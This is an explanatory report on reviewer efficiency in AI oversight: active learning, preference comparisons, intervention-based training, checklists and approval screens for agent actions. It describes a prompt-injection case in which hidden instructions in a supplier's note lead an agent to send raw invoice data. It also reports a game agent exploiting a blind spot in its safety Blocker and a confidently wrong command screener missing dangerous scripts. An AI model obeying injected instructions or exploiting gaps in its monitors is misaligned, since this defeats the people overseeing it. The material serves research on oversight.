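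Whether active learning beats random sampling can depend on how the developer measures error. *Stream-Based Active Learning with Cooperative Neural Networks for Data-Efficient Partial Inverse Design* (2026) trained a model to help design the channel that guides a car's window glass. Active learning needed 20,000 labels to reach a fit (R²) of 0.97, while random sampling needed 40,000. But when the researchers compared the most efficient active model with the best random one, the active model's average error was about 25% larger (0.063 against 0.050), even though it had more labels. R² gives extra weight to large errors, and active learning had reduced those while making the typical prediction slightly worse.

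Labels from active learning can also lose value when the developer changes models, because the cases were chosen to reduce the old model's uncertainty. Settles describes some instances in which such labels helped a different type of model and others in which they did not. Labels on randomly chosen cases don't have this drawback, which is an advantage when companies replace their models often.

### Errors the model is sure about

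Uncertainty sampling misses cases where the model is confident but wrong. Suppose a model that screens agents' commands has learned that anything resembling a routine installation is safe, and gives "python3 setup.py" a 1% chance of being dangerous whatever the script contains. The command will never rank among the most uncertain cases, so no reviewer will see it and the model's mistake will never be corrected. A committee doesn't help if all its members learned from the same labels and make the same mistake, because they will agree and the command's mutual information score will be close to zero.

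If reviewers label only the cases the model is unsure about, their answers won't reveal the errors it makes when it is confident. Suppose the model labels 10,000 cases. It is confident about 9,000 of them and wrong about 3% of those, which makes 270 errors. It is unsure about the other 1,000 and wrong about 30%, which makes 300. Its true error rate is 5.7%. A reviewer who checks 200 of the uncertain cases will find about 60 errors. If the developer applies that 30% rate to all cases, the estimate is far too high. If the developer instead assumes that the confident labels are all correct, the estimate is 3%, which misses almost half of the errors.

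A random sample from all 10,000 cases avoids both mistakes, because every error has the same chance of being in it. In a sample of 200, the reviewer can expect to find about 11 errors, including about 5 that the model was confident about. The resulting estimate of the error rate is unbiased (right on average over many samples), though any one sample could easily be off by three percentage points in either direction. The developer can add the errors the model was confident about to the training data and look for others like them.

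The developer can get a more precise estimate by drawing the 200 random cases only from those the model was confident about, and combining the result with the earlier answers:

overall error rate = 0.9 × error rate among confident cases + 0.1 × error rate among uncertain cases

In the example, this is 0.9 × 3% + 0.1 × 30%, or 5.7%. The typical sampling error falls from about 1.6 percentage points to 1.1. The calculation is valid only if the reviewer's 200 uncertain cases were chosen at random from the 1,000, and were not the most uncertain ones.

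Developers also need a random sample to set thresholds. *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* advises keeping a representative test set separate from the cases chosen for training, because the unusual mix of chosen cases can distort both the measured accuracy and the threshold a developer sets from it. An escalation threshold based only on hard cases could easily send reviewers far too many cases.

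Random samples are less useful for very rare errors. In the review that stopped after 2,908 records, about 32,500 remained unread. If the researchers had read 300 of those at random and found nothing relevant, they could have been 95% confident only that no more than about 1% of the unread records, or about 325, were relevant.

The estimate also depends on the person who checks the sample. If they catch only half of the model's errors and raise no false alarms, a true error rate of 5.7% will look like about 2.9%. Most cases in a random sample are correct and easy, so checking them is dull. Developers may get better results by spreading the sample through a reviewer's ordinary work than by assigning it in one long batch.

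## Active learning from human comparisons and interventions

When an AI output has no single right label, developers often ask reviewers which of two outputs is better and train a reward model on their choices. In other projects, a reviewer watches an agent and stops it before it does harm, and each intervention becomes a training example. Active learning can reduce the number of questions in both settings, but it can also pick questions that people answer slowly or can't answer at all.

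### How a reward model learns from comparisons

The reward model gives each output a score, r. Developers usually link these scores to people's choices with the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) ÷ [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))]

Here exp(x) is e (about 2.718) to the power of x. The prediction depends only on the difference between the scores. If the scores are equal, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 50%. It rises to 73% if A leads by one point and 95% if A leads by three. Elo ratings in chess predict the winner of a game in a similar way.

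Training adjusts the scores to make the reviewers' choices as probable as possible. It minimises the sum of −ln P over all choices, where P is the probability the model gave to each choice. If A's score is one point higher than B's, a choice of A adds 0.31 to the sum and a choice of B adds 1.31, so surprising choices move the scores more.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues used this method to train simulated robots and programs that play Atari games. Reviewers compared clips lasting one to two seconds and took 3 to 5 seconds per answer on average. A simulated robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. To allow for slips, Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time. For a pair whose scores differ by ten points, this assumption reduces what one wrong click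 adds to the training error from 10 to about 3, so the click distorts the scores much less.

### Questions that a person can answer

The Bradley–Terry prediction is exactly 50% when two outputs have the same score. A rule that picks the pair with the least certain prediction will therefore often pick two equally good outputs, which people can't tell apart.

*Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a household robot that needs to learn how fast its owner wants it to move. If the ideal speed could be anything from 0 to 10 metres per second, asking whether the owner prefers 4.9 or 5.1 would rule out half the possibilities, but hardly anyone could answer reliably.

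They traced the problem to volume removal, a popular method that chooses each question to rule out as many possible preferences as it can. They proved that a question with two identical options gets the highest possible score, because the score depends only on how evenly the predicted answers are split, and for identical options the split is perfectly even. The method works in practice only because the software searching for the best question usually returns a different one.

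Their alternative subtracts the person's expected difficulty:

score = robot's uncertainty about the answer − person's average uncertainty when answering

This is the mutual information measure from the previous section, with a range of possible preferences in place of the committee of models. Calculating the second term requires a model of how reliably people answer, for which Bıyık and colleagues used Bradley–Terry.

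Suppose that the owner's liking for a speed drops by one point for every metre per second away from their ideal. An owner whose ideal is 3 metres per second would choose 4.9 over 5.1 only 55% of the time, but would choose 2 over 8 about 98% of the time. Averaged over all possible ideals, the two questions score as follows:

| Question | Robot's uncertainty (bits) | Person's uncertainty (bits) | Score (bits) |
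|---|---|---|---|
| 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second? | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 2 or 8 metres per second? | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.76 |

The robot can't predict the answer to either question. But most owners can answer the second one confidently, so its answer provides about 100 times as much information as the first, calculated before rounding.

Bıyık and colleagues first tested the rule on 100 simulated people in four tasks, including driving a car and tossing an object into a basket. It learned their preferences faster than volume removal in every task. It also led to fewer wrong answers than volume removal, especially early on, and slightly fewer than random questions. Letting the simulated people answer "about equal" reduced wrong answers further.

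Fifteen people then answered questions about the driving and tossing tasks, and 12 about a real robot reaching for an object. Each person answered 30 questions, 15 from each rule, in random order and without knowing which rule had produced them. People rated the new rule's questions as easier in all three tasks. They also reported fewer pairs they couldn't tell apart, though the difference was statistically significant only in the two simulated tasks. In those tasks, they then compared two movements, one based on their answers to each rule's questions, and significantly preferred the new rule's movement.

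This is good evidence that a question can be both informative and easy. It is weaker evidence that active learning beats random choice, because the people in the study answered no randomly chosen questions. Their ratings also measured how easy a question felt, not how long it took to answer. The rule also relies on its model of the person, so if a tired reviewer answers less reliably than the model predicts, they will make unexpected mistakes on questions that should be easy.

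The same approach gives a rule for when to stop asking questions. The developer sets the minimum information, in bits, that each question must be expected to provide. This minimum can depend on how long the question takes to answer or how many similar questions the person has already seen. The robot stops when no remaining question meets its minimum. With a minimum of 0.1 bits, it would ask about 2 and 8 metres per second but not about 4.9 and 5.1. Bıyık and colleagues proved that stopping then loses nothing, because a later question can't on average provide more information than the best one available now. Their proof assumes that the minimums stay fixed, so it might be worth resuming after a break if the reviewer then finds the questions easier.

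### Choosing pairs by disagreement

Christiano and colleagues had tried a simpler way of choosing questions two years earlier. They trained three reward models on different samples of the answers, generated ten times as many pairs of clips as they needed, and showed reviewers the pairs on which the three models' predictions varied most. Compared with choosing pairs at random, this had mixed results and made performance worse in some tasks. Reviewers' mistakes on hard questions can't explain the failures, because this comparison used simulated answers that always matched the true score.

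The timing of the questions had a clearer effect. When all the comparisons came from the start of training, results were poor. In Pong, for example, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any. *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* (2022), a later study of robot tasks, also found that choosing pairs by disagreement helped in some tasks and made no difference in others.

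Three tests on language models in 2026 reached very different conclusions. In the most favourable, *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind had a language model write 16 responses to each prompt. Their system then selected for comparison the pair on which 100 versions of the reward model differed most. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, the language model did as well as one trained in the ordinary way on 200,000.

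Choosing pairs on which versions of the reward model disagree tends to rule out pairs that people can't tell apart, because every version will predict about 50% for them. For one prompt that asked whether a comment was positive or negative, the versions disagreed least on "Positive" and "Positive sentiment" and most on "positive" and "Neutral".

Better questions account for only part of the tenfold saving. The system also updated the language model after every 64 comparisons instead of waiting until the end, which helped considerably even when the pairs were chosen at random. Asghari and colleagues project a thousandfold saving at one million comparisons, but this extends their curves far beyond the data. Earlier studies they cite found twofold to fivefold savings.

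In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) compared several rules for choosing pairs of responses from 30 language models. They used the chosen pairs to fine-tune a language model directly and to train a separate reward model. The table shows how much each score improved, on a scale from 0 to 1. Differences of less than about 0.008 in the first column and 0.02 in the second could be due to chance.

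| Pair selected | Gain from fine-tuning | Gain in reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| Most uncertain comparison | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Two responses likely to be among the best | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| Largest plausible gap in quality | 0.120 | 0.339 |
| Small model's response against a large model's, with no labels | 0.137 | 0.100 |

For fine-tuning, choosing uncertain pairs worked worse than choosing pairs at random. Pairs with a large gap in quality worked much better, and 5,000 to 10,000 of them beat 60,000 random pairs. The reduction in data was smaller for reward models, which needed about 40,000 selected pairs to match the full set of ordinary pairs.

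This differs from *Asking Easy Questions*, in which a question with a predictable answer is worth little, because the two studies had different goals. Bıyık and colleagues wanted to find out what a person prefers. In fine-tuning, the language model learns to produce responses like the better one and avoid responses like the worse one, and a large gap between them makes the difference clearer even if everyone could have predicted the verdict. The last row is the extreme case, since it assumes that the large model's response is better and nobody has to judge anything. That was enough for fine-tuning, but it produced a poor reward model.

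The third test found almost no benefit. *Random Is Hard to Beat* used four language models with up to seven billion parameters. Its selection rule first picked the prompts on which the model was most uncertain, then the pairs of responses with the largest predicted gap in quality. With OpenAI's GPT-5 as judge, a model trained on random pairs beat its starting version 54.7% of the time, and one trained on selected pairs did so 49.0% of the time. Selection also made each round of training take about 20 times as long, 181 seconds instead of 9. It saved no labels here, though the longer training could be worthwhile if it saved reviewers' time.

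Selection did help prevent collapse in one of the smaller models. When a safety-focused reward model was the judge, random pairs reduced this model's accuracy on general benchmarks by about 10 points on average, while selected pairs left it unchanged. The average is very uncertain because it comes from three runs with widely varying results. Win rates can also be misleading. In one run, the model ended up giving only empty responses, yet its win rate rose above 70%.

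The source of the responses may explain why large gaps helped in Melikidze and colleagues' work but not in this study. Thirty models of different sizes produce responses of very different quality, while several responses from one model are likely to be similar. A developer who wants clear comparisons may therefore gain more from varied responses than from a better selection rule.

None of the three tests used human reviewers. Asghari and colleagues simulated people's choices with a reward model trained on real human feedback, and the other two studies used AI judges. The tests show how many labels a method can save, but not how much human time.

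### Learning from blocked actions

Reviewers can also teach an agent by blocking its bad actions. In *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017), a person watched an agent play an Atari game for about four and a half hours. Whenever the agent was about to do something unacceptable, the person substituted a safe action, and the agent received a penalty. The researchers then trained a second model, the Blocker, to imitate these decisions and take over from the person. They set its threshold low enough to catch almost every bad action, which also caused some false alarms.

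The agent was forbidden to move the paddle too close to the bottom of the screen in Pong and to shoot its own defences in Space Invaders. The Blocker prevented every such act in both games. In Road Runner, where the agent had to avoid dying on the first level, the Blocker reduced deaths from 50 to 1 per 10,000 frames. The Blocker trained on one Pong agent also worked perfectly on several others, including one trained to seek out the forbidden zone, so a single set of human decisions could protect many agents.

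An early version for Road Runner failed because the agent learned to earn more points by dying in an unfamiliar corner of the screen, where the Blocker didn't detect the danger. Saunders and colleagues went back to the 20,000 frames they had labelled, spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes and retrained the Blocker. The death rate fell by a factor of 20. They found some of the mistakes by looking for frames where the Blocker's output differed from the human label. This low-effort form of active learning uses the model's output to direct reviewers to their own likely errors instead of to new cases.

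They also estimated how much human time the method needs:

time = seconds per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

In Pong, the reviewer collected 120 examples of catastrophes, meaning attempts at a forbidden act. The untrained agent made one attempt about every 166 observations, and each observation took the reviewer 0.8 seconds, so the work took about 4.4 hours, or about two minutes per example. After the agent learned to avoid the act, attempts fell to about one in 100,000 observations. Collecting 120 examples from that agent would have taken about 110 days of non-stop watching, or 22 hours per example. People also tend to miss events that rare, so many of the examples might never have entered the training data.

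Saunders and colleagues suggest calling the reviewer only when the agent approaches danger or enters unfamiliar territory. If this removed enough safe observations to restore the original ratio of 166 to 1, the 110 days would fall back to 4.4 hours. But they point out that the rule for calling the reviewer must never miss a new kind of catastrophe. For some tasks they propose blocking any unfamiliar action and letting the reviewer judge it later, so nobody has to stand by.

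### When a robot should call for help

Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, developed a method of this kind for robots that learn by imitating people. The robot works alone until it calls a person, who takes over the controls for a while, and it then learns from the person's actions. It calls for help in two situations:

- The situation is novel, meaning that several versions of the robot's control program, trained on different samples of human actions, disagree about what to do.
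- The situation is risky, meaning that the robot has a low estimated chance of completing the task, as when a ring is stuck against the peg it should go over.

The robot needs to test for both novelty and risk because a familiar situation can still be difficult, and the risk estimate is unreliable in situations unlike those in the training data. The user chooses how often the robot may ask for help, for example in 1% of time steps, and the method sets both thresholds to match. In one experiment, novelty triggered requests in 1.15% of steps and risk in 0.79%.

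Hoque and colleagues count the cost of interruptions as well as the work itself:

burden = number of interventions × (time lost in switching + actions per intervention)

To reduce switching, the robot takes back control only when its estimated risk is well below the level that triggers a call and its chosen action is close to the person's. This makes interventions longer but less frequent. When a simulated robot learned to put a ring over a peg, ThriftyDAgger called for help 0.9 times per successful attempt and required 44 human actions, while SafeDAgger, an older method, called 3.9 times and required 20 actions. ThriftyDAgger is therefore less work if each switch takes the person longer than about eight actions.

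The robot also learned more with ThriftyDAgger. After training, it succeeded without help in 73 of 100 attempts, compared with 24 for SafeDAgger and 57 for HG-DAgger, in which a person watches constantly and decides when to step in. ThriftyDAgger's score fell to 49 without either the novelty test or the risk test.

Ten people then supervised three simulated robots at once and could play a card-matching game only when no robot needed help. With HG-DAgger, they had to watch the robots throughout and didn't play.

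| Method | Interventions | Human actions | Robot tasks completed | Card pairs found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 10.6 | 198 | 5.1 | – |
| SafeDAgger | 22.1 | 234 | 3.0 | 17.7 |
| LazyDAgger | 10.0 | 220 | 5.1 | 20.9 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 7.9 | 179 | 9.2 | 33.0 |

The card game is a good measure of attention because it shows how much other work people could do. With ThriftyDAgger, they found 58% more pairs than with LazyDAgger, the next best method, and the robots completed 80% more tasks. People also completed more tasks this way than when they watched constantly, so waiting for a call did not reduce their control. However, the study was small, and a missed call could only make a simulation fail. A limit on calls is harder to justify where a missed call could injure someone, because the number of dangerous situations may exceed the limit.

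Later systems have mostly left people to decide when to step in, according to *UniIntervene++* (2026). The paper's method goes further than ThriftyDAgger by having a second AI agent decide when to intervene, what to do and when to return control. The person remains only as a final safeguard and so must watch for rare events, the task Bainbridge warned about.

### Correct answers per minute

For a reviewer who tires, the number of correct answers per minute of attention is a better measure of active learning than the number of labels. Most studies count labels, which treats a three-second answer the same as a three-minute one, and a guess the same as a considered judgement.

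Suppose reviewers take 30 seconds to compare two random responses and are right 90% of the time, but take 45 seconds and are right 70% of the time on pairs chosen by active learning. Random pairs then produce 1.8 correct answers a minute, and selected pairs about 0.9. Counting correct answers overrates the selected pairs, because reviewers would get half of them right by guessing. By the earlier formula for flipped labels, random pairs are worth about 1.3 perfect labels a minute and selected pairs about 0.2. Active learning would therefore have to reduce the number of perfect labels needed to about one-sixth to match random selection.

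The invented figures in this example may exaggerate the difference, but its direction is plausible because uncertain cases are often hard for people too. *On the Limitations of Simulating Active Learning* (2023) notes that simulations treat every case as equally quick to label. *A Survey of Active Learning for Natural Language Processing* (2022) suggests that actual labelling time is probably the best measure of effort.

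Measured labelling times suggest that the penalty can be small. For *dopanim*, Herde, Huseljic and colleagues (2024) collected more than 52,000 labels from 20 people for photographs of easily confused animals. Images chosen by uncertainty sampling took almost a second longer to label on average, but still led to higher accuracy for a given number of labels. An extra second matters little if a label takes 20 seconds, but would cut labels per minute by a quarter if it takes three. These timings also may not apply to reading and comparing two long AI responses. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) warns that the prompts on which AI judges disagree most may be longer or draw wordier responses, so selecting them could add reading time.

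People also answer close comparisons more slowly and less reliably. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) cites psychological research showing that people answer faster when they have a strong preference. In the three-day repeat test described earlier, people repeated their choice less often when their first preference was slight.

A developer can learn more from the same number of questions by recording how long reviewers take to answer. If two people prefer response A, but one decides in two seconds and the other in twenty, the first probably has the stronger preference. In *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025), a method that combined choices with answering times significantly outperformed one that used choices alone on tests of image preferences. But a tired reviewer may answer quickly because they have stopped reading, or slowly because they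 are distracted, so a developer would need to check that answering times still reflect preference late in a session.

The length of each case also affects how much time reviewers need. Christiano and colleagues found that people took some time to understand even very short clips, while for longer clips the time grew roughly in line with length. They therefore chose the shortest clips for which this held, so that reviewers didn't spend most of their time working out what they were looking at. Developers can also choose who answers, since an expert may need only a few seconds for a comparison that a novice would have to guess at. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes methods that send each question to the reviewer whose expertise should be most useful, and others that choose the conversation and the reviewer together.

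## Checklists and structured evidence

A reviewer can also give more correct answers per minute if each case is easier to judge. A checklist shows the reviewer what to look for, and a well-organised screen puts the relevant facts in one place.

### What a checklist can change

A checklist reminds reviewers what to check, so they don't have to recall it themselves. Someone who reads "test a charge followed by an equal refund" doesn't need to think of refunds unaided, whereas the programmers in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues did. The list also sets the order of the checks, so an interrupted reviewer is less likely to skip one, and it gives every reviewer the same criteria.

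*Safer and faster*, a study of a checklist for dental implants, notes that clinicians often make errors they know how to prevent. It cites an estimate that a checklist could prevent only 21.1% of operations on the wrong side of the body.

A checklist can't fix every cause of error. It may leave out the hazard that matters. The reviewer may lack the knowledge to interpret what they find, or the evidence may be missing, as when a prompt shows "python3 setup.py" but not what the script does. Bad cases also remain rare, so reviewers still learn that the answer is nearly always "fine", and after 50 uses the checklist itself is another repeated prompt.

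### Surgery in eight hospitals and in Ontario

The best-known evidence comes from operating theatres. In *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009) tested a 19-item World Health Organization checklist in eight hospitals in eight countries. Surgical teams paused before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient left the room. During these pauses, they confirmed aloud, for example, who the patient was, where they were going to operate and whether they had counted all the sponges.

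Complications fell from 11.0% among 3,733 patients before the checklist to 7.0% among 3,955 afterwards, and deaths in hospital fell from 1.5% to 0.8%. The share of patients who received all six tracked safety measures rose from 34.2% to 56.7%. Even with the checklist, teams left out at least one measure for more than 40% of patients.

Results from two of the hospitals suggest different explanations. In one, the share of patients who received antibiotics correctly rose from 29.8% to 96.2%, wound infections fell from 20.5% to 3.6%, and overall complications fell from 21.4% to 5.5%. The checklist probably helped there by prompting staff to give a treatment they had often left out. In the other, teams had already carried out all six measures for 94% of patients and did not improve on that afterwards, yet complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. Better teamwork could explain this, but so could some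 unrelated change, or staff trying harder because they knew about the study. Results were similar whether or not an observer was in the room, which makes the last explanation somewhat less likely.

In 2010, Ontario began requiring hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared three-month periods before and after 101 hospitals adopted one, with more than 100,000 operations in each period. The risk of death went from 0.71% to 0.65% and the risk of complications from 3.86% to 3.82%, but neither change was statistically significant. The results are compatible with anything from a 20% reduction in the odds of death to a 3% increase. That range includes a modest benefit, but not the halving of deaths in the eight-hospital study.

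### Ticking boxes or an exaggerated effect

Many experts blamed the way Ontario had introduced the checklist. The Incidental Economist's *Why didn't checklists make surgery safer in Ontario?* quotes an editorial by Lucian Leape, who thought the checklist had probably failed because it "was not actually used", although hospitals reported using it in at least 98% of operations. Atul Gawande, a surgeon who helped develop the checklist, argued in *When checklists work and when they don't* that three months was too soon to measure results and that Ontario had not trained its surgical teams. After the British government required the checklist, hospitals there also reported almost universal use, but observers found that teams followed the critical elements in only 9% of cases.

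Facey, Baxter and colleagues (2024), in *Surgical safety checklist compliance process as a moral hazard*, later saw how such figures can arise. They observed 51 operations at a large teaching hospital that had to report under Ontario's rule. Nurses often ticked every box in advance, in one case while colleagues were still anesthetizing the patient. The hospital wanted every record complete, nurses could be told weeks later that an empty box was an error, and many believed they had to answer "yes". Teams rarely held the discussion that should end each operation, but the nurses' records showed it as done. The study covered one hospital several years after the rule began, so it doesn't prove that the same thing happened across Ontario in 2010, but it shows that near-perfect reported compliance is poor evidence that anyone did the checks.

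Urbach and colleagues suspected that earlier studies had exaggerated the benefit of surgical checklists. In *Adoption of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (2014), they noted that many checklist items were already standard practice in North American hospitals, and that teams tend to omit the checklist in emergencies, when patients are most likely to die. Any comparison that counts only patients with a completed checklist will therefore make the checklist look more effective than it is.

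Supporters and critics of checklists sometimes read the same data in opposite ways. In *Is WHO's surgical safety checklist being hyped?*, a debate published in 2019, Urbach and Justin Dimick observed that a checklist programme in South Carolina had no overall effect on deaths in the state. Haynes and Gawande replied that deaths fell by 22% in the hospitals that completed the programme. The programme may work when hospitals carry it out, or hospitals that were already improving may have been more likely to finish it.

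A randomised trial avoids part of this problem. In *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes*, Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues drew lots to decide the order in which five surgical specialties at two Norwegian hospitals would start using the checklist. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%. Deaths fell from 1.6% to 1.0%, which could be chance. Urbach and Dimick objected that the trial left out patients whose teams had skipped parts of the checklist, but including them only reduces the fall in complications from 8.4 to 7.5 percentage points. They also objected that the trial was not blinded, which is a stronger objection because hospital doctors recorded the complications.

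Checklists probably reduce complications when they get people to take steps they had been skipping. The evidence that they save lives is weaker, and if ticking boxes is mandatory, people may tick them without doing the checks. A company writing a checklist for reviewers of AI-written code would probably do better to ask for results than for ticks. A reviewer can tick "refunds checked" without running the test, but would find it hard to answer "What balance does the program show after a charge and an equal refund?" without running it. The form should also accept "not done", or reviewers will learn to write something else when they haven't done a check.

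### Rubrics for judging AI outputs

A rubric, which lists criteria for scoring an answer, is the equivalent of a checklist for people who label AI outputs. If reviewers disagree because they interpret "helpful" differently, separate and explicit criteria should help them agree more often. Recent studies only partly support this idea.

People can agree well when the question is narrow. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), people judged whether an AI response committed one specific rubric violation. Pairs of reviewers agreed in 88.9% of 90 comparisons, with a κ (agreement beyond chance) of 0.76. But nobody judged the same responses without the rubric, so the high agreement may not be due to the rubric. More detailed scales seem to lower agreement. *Grading Open-Text Legal Answers, from Law School Exams to Trustworthy Rubric Judges* (2026), a review of research on marking, reports this pattern, which also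 appeared in *SalamahBench* when reviewers had three safety categories instead of two.

*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared scoring answers against a rubric with choosing the better of two. Practising lawyers judged answers to 30 legal tasks, using the rubric for some answers and paired choices for others. The answers were written at three levels of quality. The lawyers' choices matched the intended order of quality with a rank correlation of about 0.91, compared with 0.15 for their rubric scores. Choosing also took less than half as long. When using the rubric, the lawyers agreed with each other only moderately.

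This is a poor result for rubrics, but the test may have favoured overall impressions. As *Grading Open-Text Legal Answers* points out, the better answers in *JudgmentBench* were better in every respect. Real answers often differ in which issues they cover, and a rubric is meant to detect that. The researchers also hadn't checked their rubrics against answers that already had grades, so a better rubric might have changed the result.

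The wording of a rubric matters too. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (2026) found that representative examples and added context tended to increase agreement between AI judges and humans, while complexity reduced it. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), clearer rubrics made AI judges agree more with each other but not with people. Human reviewers could have the same problem. If a rubric covers only whether code runs and passes its tests, two reviewers will agree, wrongly, that the code that ignores refunds is fine.

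These studies support short rubrics with narrow questions and concrete examples, but they don't establish that breaking a judgement into items makes human reviewers agree more than they would without a rubric.

### Four approval screens

A checklist can't supply evidence that the screen leaves out. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (November 2026) tested how much better people decide whether to approve an agent's actions when the screen shows them more evidence.

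In one of its examples, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called "report.csv", which it then asks to send. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks ordinary. A reviewer can spot the problem only by connecting the file to the earlier copying and the user's restriction.

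The researchers recruited 80 unpaid volunteers and assigned 20 to each of four screens:

- The plain prompt gave a short description of the action.
- The detailed prompt added the exact details of the action, such as the file and recipient.
- The log added the user's original instructions and a list of everything the agent had done, in time order.
- The consequence screen contained the same facts as the log but organised them around the effect of the action.

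For the invoices, the consequence screen quoted the user's restriction and showed that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. It highlighted the two steps that supported this description, and the reviewer could open and check them. It didn't indicate whether the action broke the restriction.

Each person made two practice decisions and then 12 real ones, for a total of 960 real decisions across all participants. Half of the requests were unsafe. Afterwards, participants rated their workload on a standard questionnaire, scored here from 0 to 100.

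| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Comprehension questions correct | Median time per decision | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s | 27.3 |
| Detailed prompt | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s | 31.6 |
| Log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s | 44.3 |
| Consequence screen | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s | 43.0 |

Unsafe approvals fell by more than half between the plain prompt and the consequence screen. Some of this drop came from greater caution, because people also refused more safe requests. Sensitivity (d′), calculated from the group totals, was about 1.3 with the plain prompt and 1.8 with the consequence screen. If people had improved this much at telling safe requests from unsafe ones but refused safe ones no more often, they would have approved about 35% of the unsafe requests. By this rough calculation, better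 discrimination accounts for about two-thirds of the drop in unsafe approvals and greater caution for the rest.

Most of the gain came from adding facts, and the further gain from organising them is uncertain. After statistical adjustment, people approved 7.9 percentage points fewer unsafe requests with the consequence screen than with the log, but the plausible range ran from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. They also decided about five seconds faster, though the true difference could be close to zero. On violations that depended on a chain of several steps, there were 7 unsafe approvals out of 30 with each screen, possibly because a single sentence is too short to explain such a chain.

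The study was exploratory, and its participants had reason to stay alert, since they made only 12 decisions and half of the requests were unsafe. Nobody knows whether they would still read the consequence screen after 200 harmless requests.

The statements on the screen were also always correct. In ordinary use, software would have to work out the consequences. A confident but wrong statement could mislead people, as the green check marks may have done in the study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues. In a separate test on 120 violations, the researchers' monitoring software detected 107, missed 7 and reported too little evidence to judge the other 6. It detected fewer when its record of the agent's actions was incomplete.

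### Better screens need shorter queues

The consequence screen took people twice as long as the plain prompt and felt much more demanding. Whether the extra time and effort are worthwhile depends on the length of the queue. In the first section's example, a filter flagged 54 of an agent's 1,000 actions, of which 4.5 on average were dangerous. At the rates in this experiment, a reviewer with the plain prompt would catch about 2.0 of the dangerous actions in 15 minutes and refuse about 4 safe ones. With the consequence screen, they would catch about 3.4 in 30 minutes and refuse about 7 safe ones. The extra 15 minutes seems worthwhile. Without the filter, reviewing all 1,000 actions with the consequence screen would take more than nine hours.

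If time is short, the plain prompt can be the better choice. Suppose a reviewer has one hour, requests arrive in random order and unreviewed requests go ahead. The reviewer can judge about 220 requests with the plain prompt or 108 with the consequence screen. The consequence screen catches more unsafe requests if the queue has fewer than about 180 requests in total. In a longer queue, the plain prompt catches more, because the reviewer reaches enough extra requests to make up for judging each one less well. This estimate treats the median times as averages and ignores fatigue. If the more demanding consequence screen tires people faster, it will lose its advantage at a shorter queue length.

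The researchers suggest having software settle the cases it can judge and sending reviewers only the uncertain ones. When their monitor blocked every action it judged unsafe or couldn't judge, successful attacks fell from 52 to 6 out of 120 with one agent and from 58 to 7 with another. Each agent also completed four fewer of its 120 legitimate tasks.

In the separate test, which also included 120 safe actions, the monitor was uncertain about only 8 of the 240 actions. At 33 seconds each, a reviewer could judge those 8 in under five minutes, compared with more than two hours for all 240. The reviewer would probably need longer, since these are the cases with missing evidence, and would not see the seven violations that the monitor had passed as safe.

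## Offering prepared answers to choose from

Even with good evidence on the screen, a reviewer who refuses an agent's action tells it only what not to do. They may then have to write an instruction, which takes more effort than clicking "yes". To avoid this, the system can prepare several courses of action and let the reviewer pick one. For example, an agent that finds a colleague's files among those it was about to delete could offer to delete only the user's files, archive everything or stop. The Claude Code prompt described in the first section has four answers, but three of them allow the same command and differ only in how the agent treats later commands.

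### How a robot decides when to ask

Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, built a system of this type called KnowNo. In their example, someone tells a kitchen robot to "place the bowl in the microwave" when there are two bowls on the counter, one plastic and one metal. The robot proceeds as follows:

1. A language model writes four possible next steps, and the software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here".
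2. The model gives each option a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to be right.
3. The software discards every option that scores below a threshold.
4. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, it asks the user to choose.

The threshold comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns a model's scores into a set of answers containing the right one with a chosen probability. It needs a collection of past cases with known right answers, called calibration cases. For each of these N cases, the developer calculates

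s = 1 − score the model gave to the right option

A high s means that the model did badly on that case. If the developer accepts a failure rate of ε, then

q = the k-th smallest value of s, where k = (N + 1) × (1 − ε), rounded up

and the robot keeps every option with a score of at least 1 − q.

Suppose the developer has 19 calibration cases and wants the right option in the set 85% of the time. Then k is 20 × 0.85, or 17, so q is the third-largest value of s. If the three lowest scores the model gave to a right option were 0.08, 0.15 and 0.22, q is 0.78 and the threshold is 0.22. For a target of 95%, k is 19 and the threshold drops to 0.08.

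| Option | Score | Kept at 85% | Kept at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put the plastic bowl in the microwave | 0.48 | Yes | Yes |
| Put the metal bowl in the microwave | 0.30 | Yes | Yes |
| Put both bowls in the microwave | 0.12 | No | Yes |
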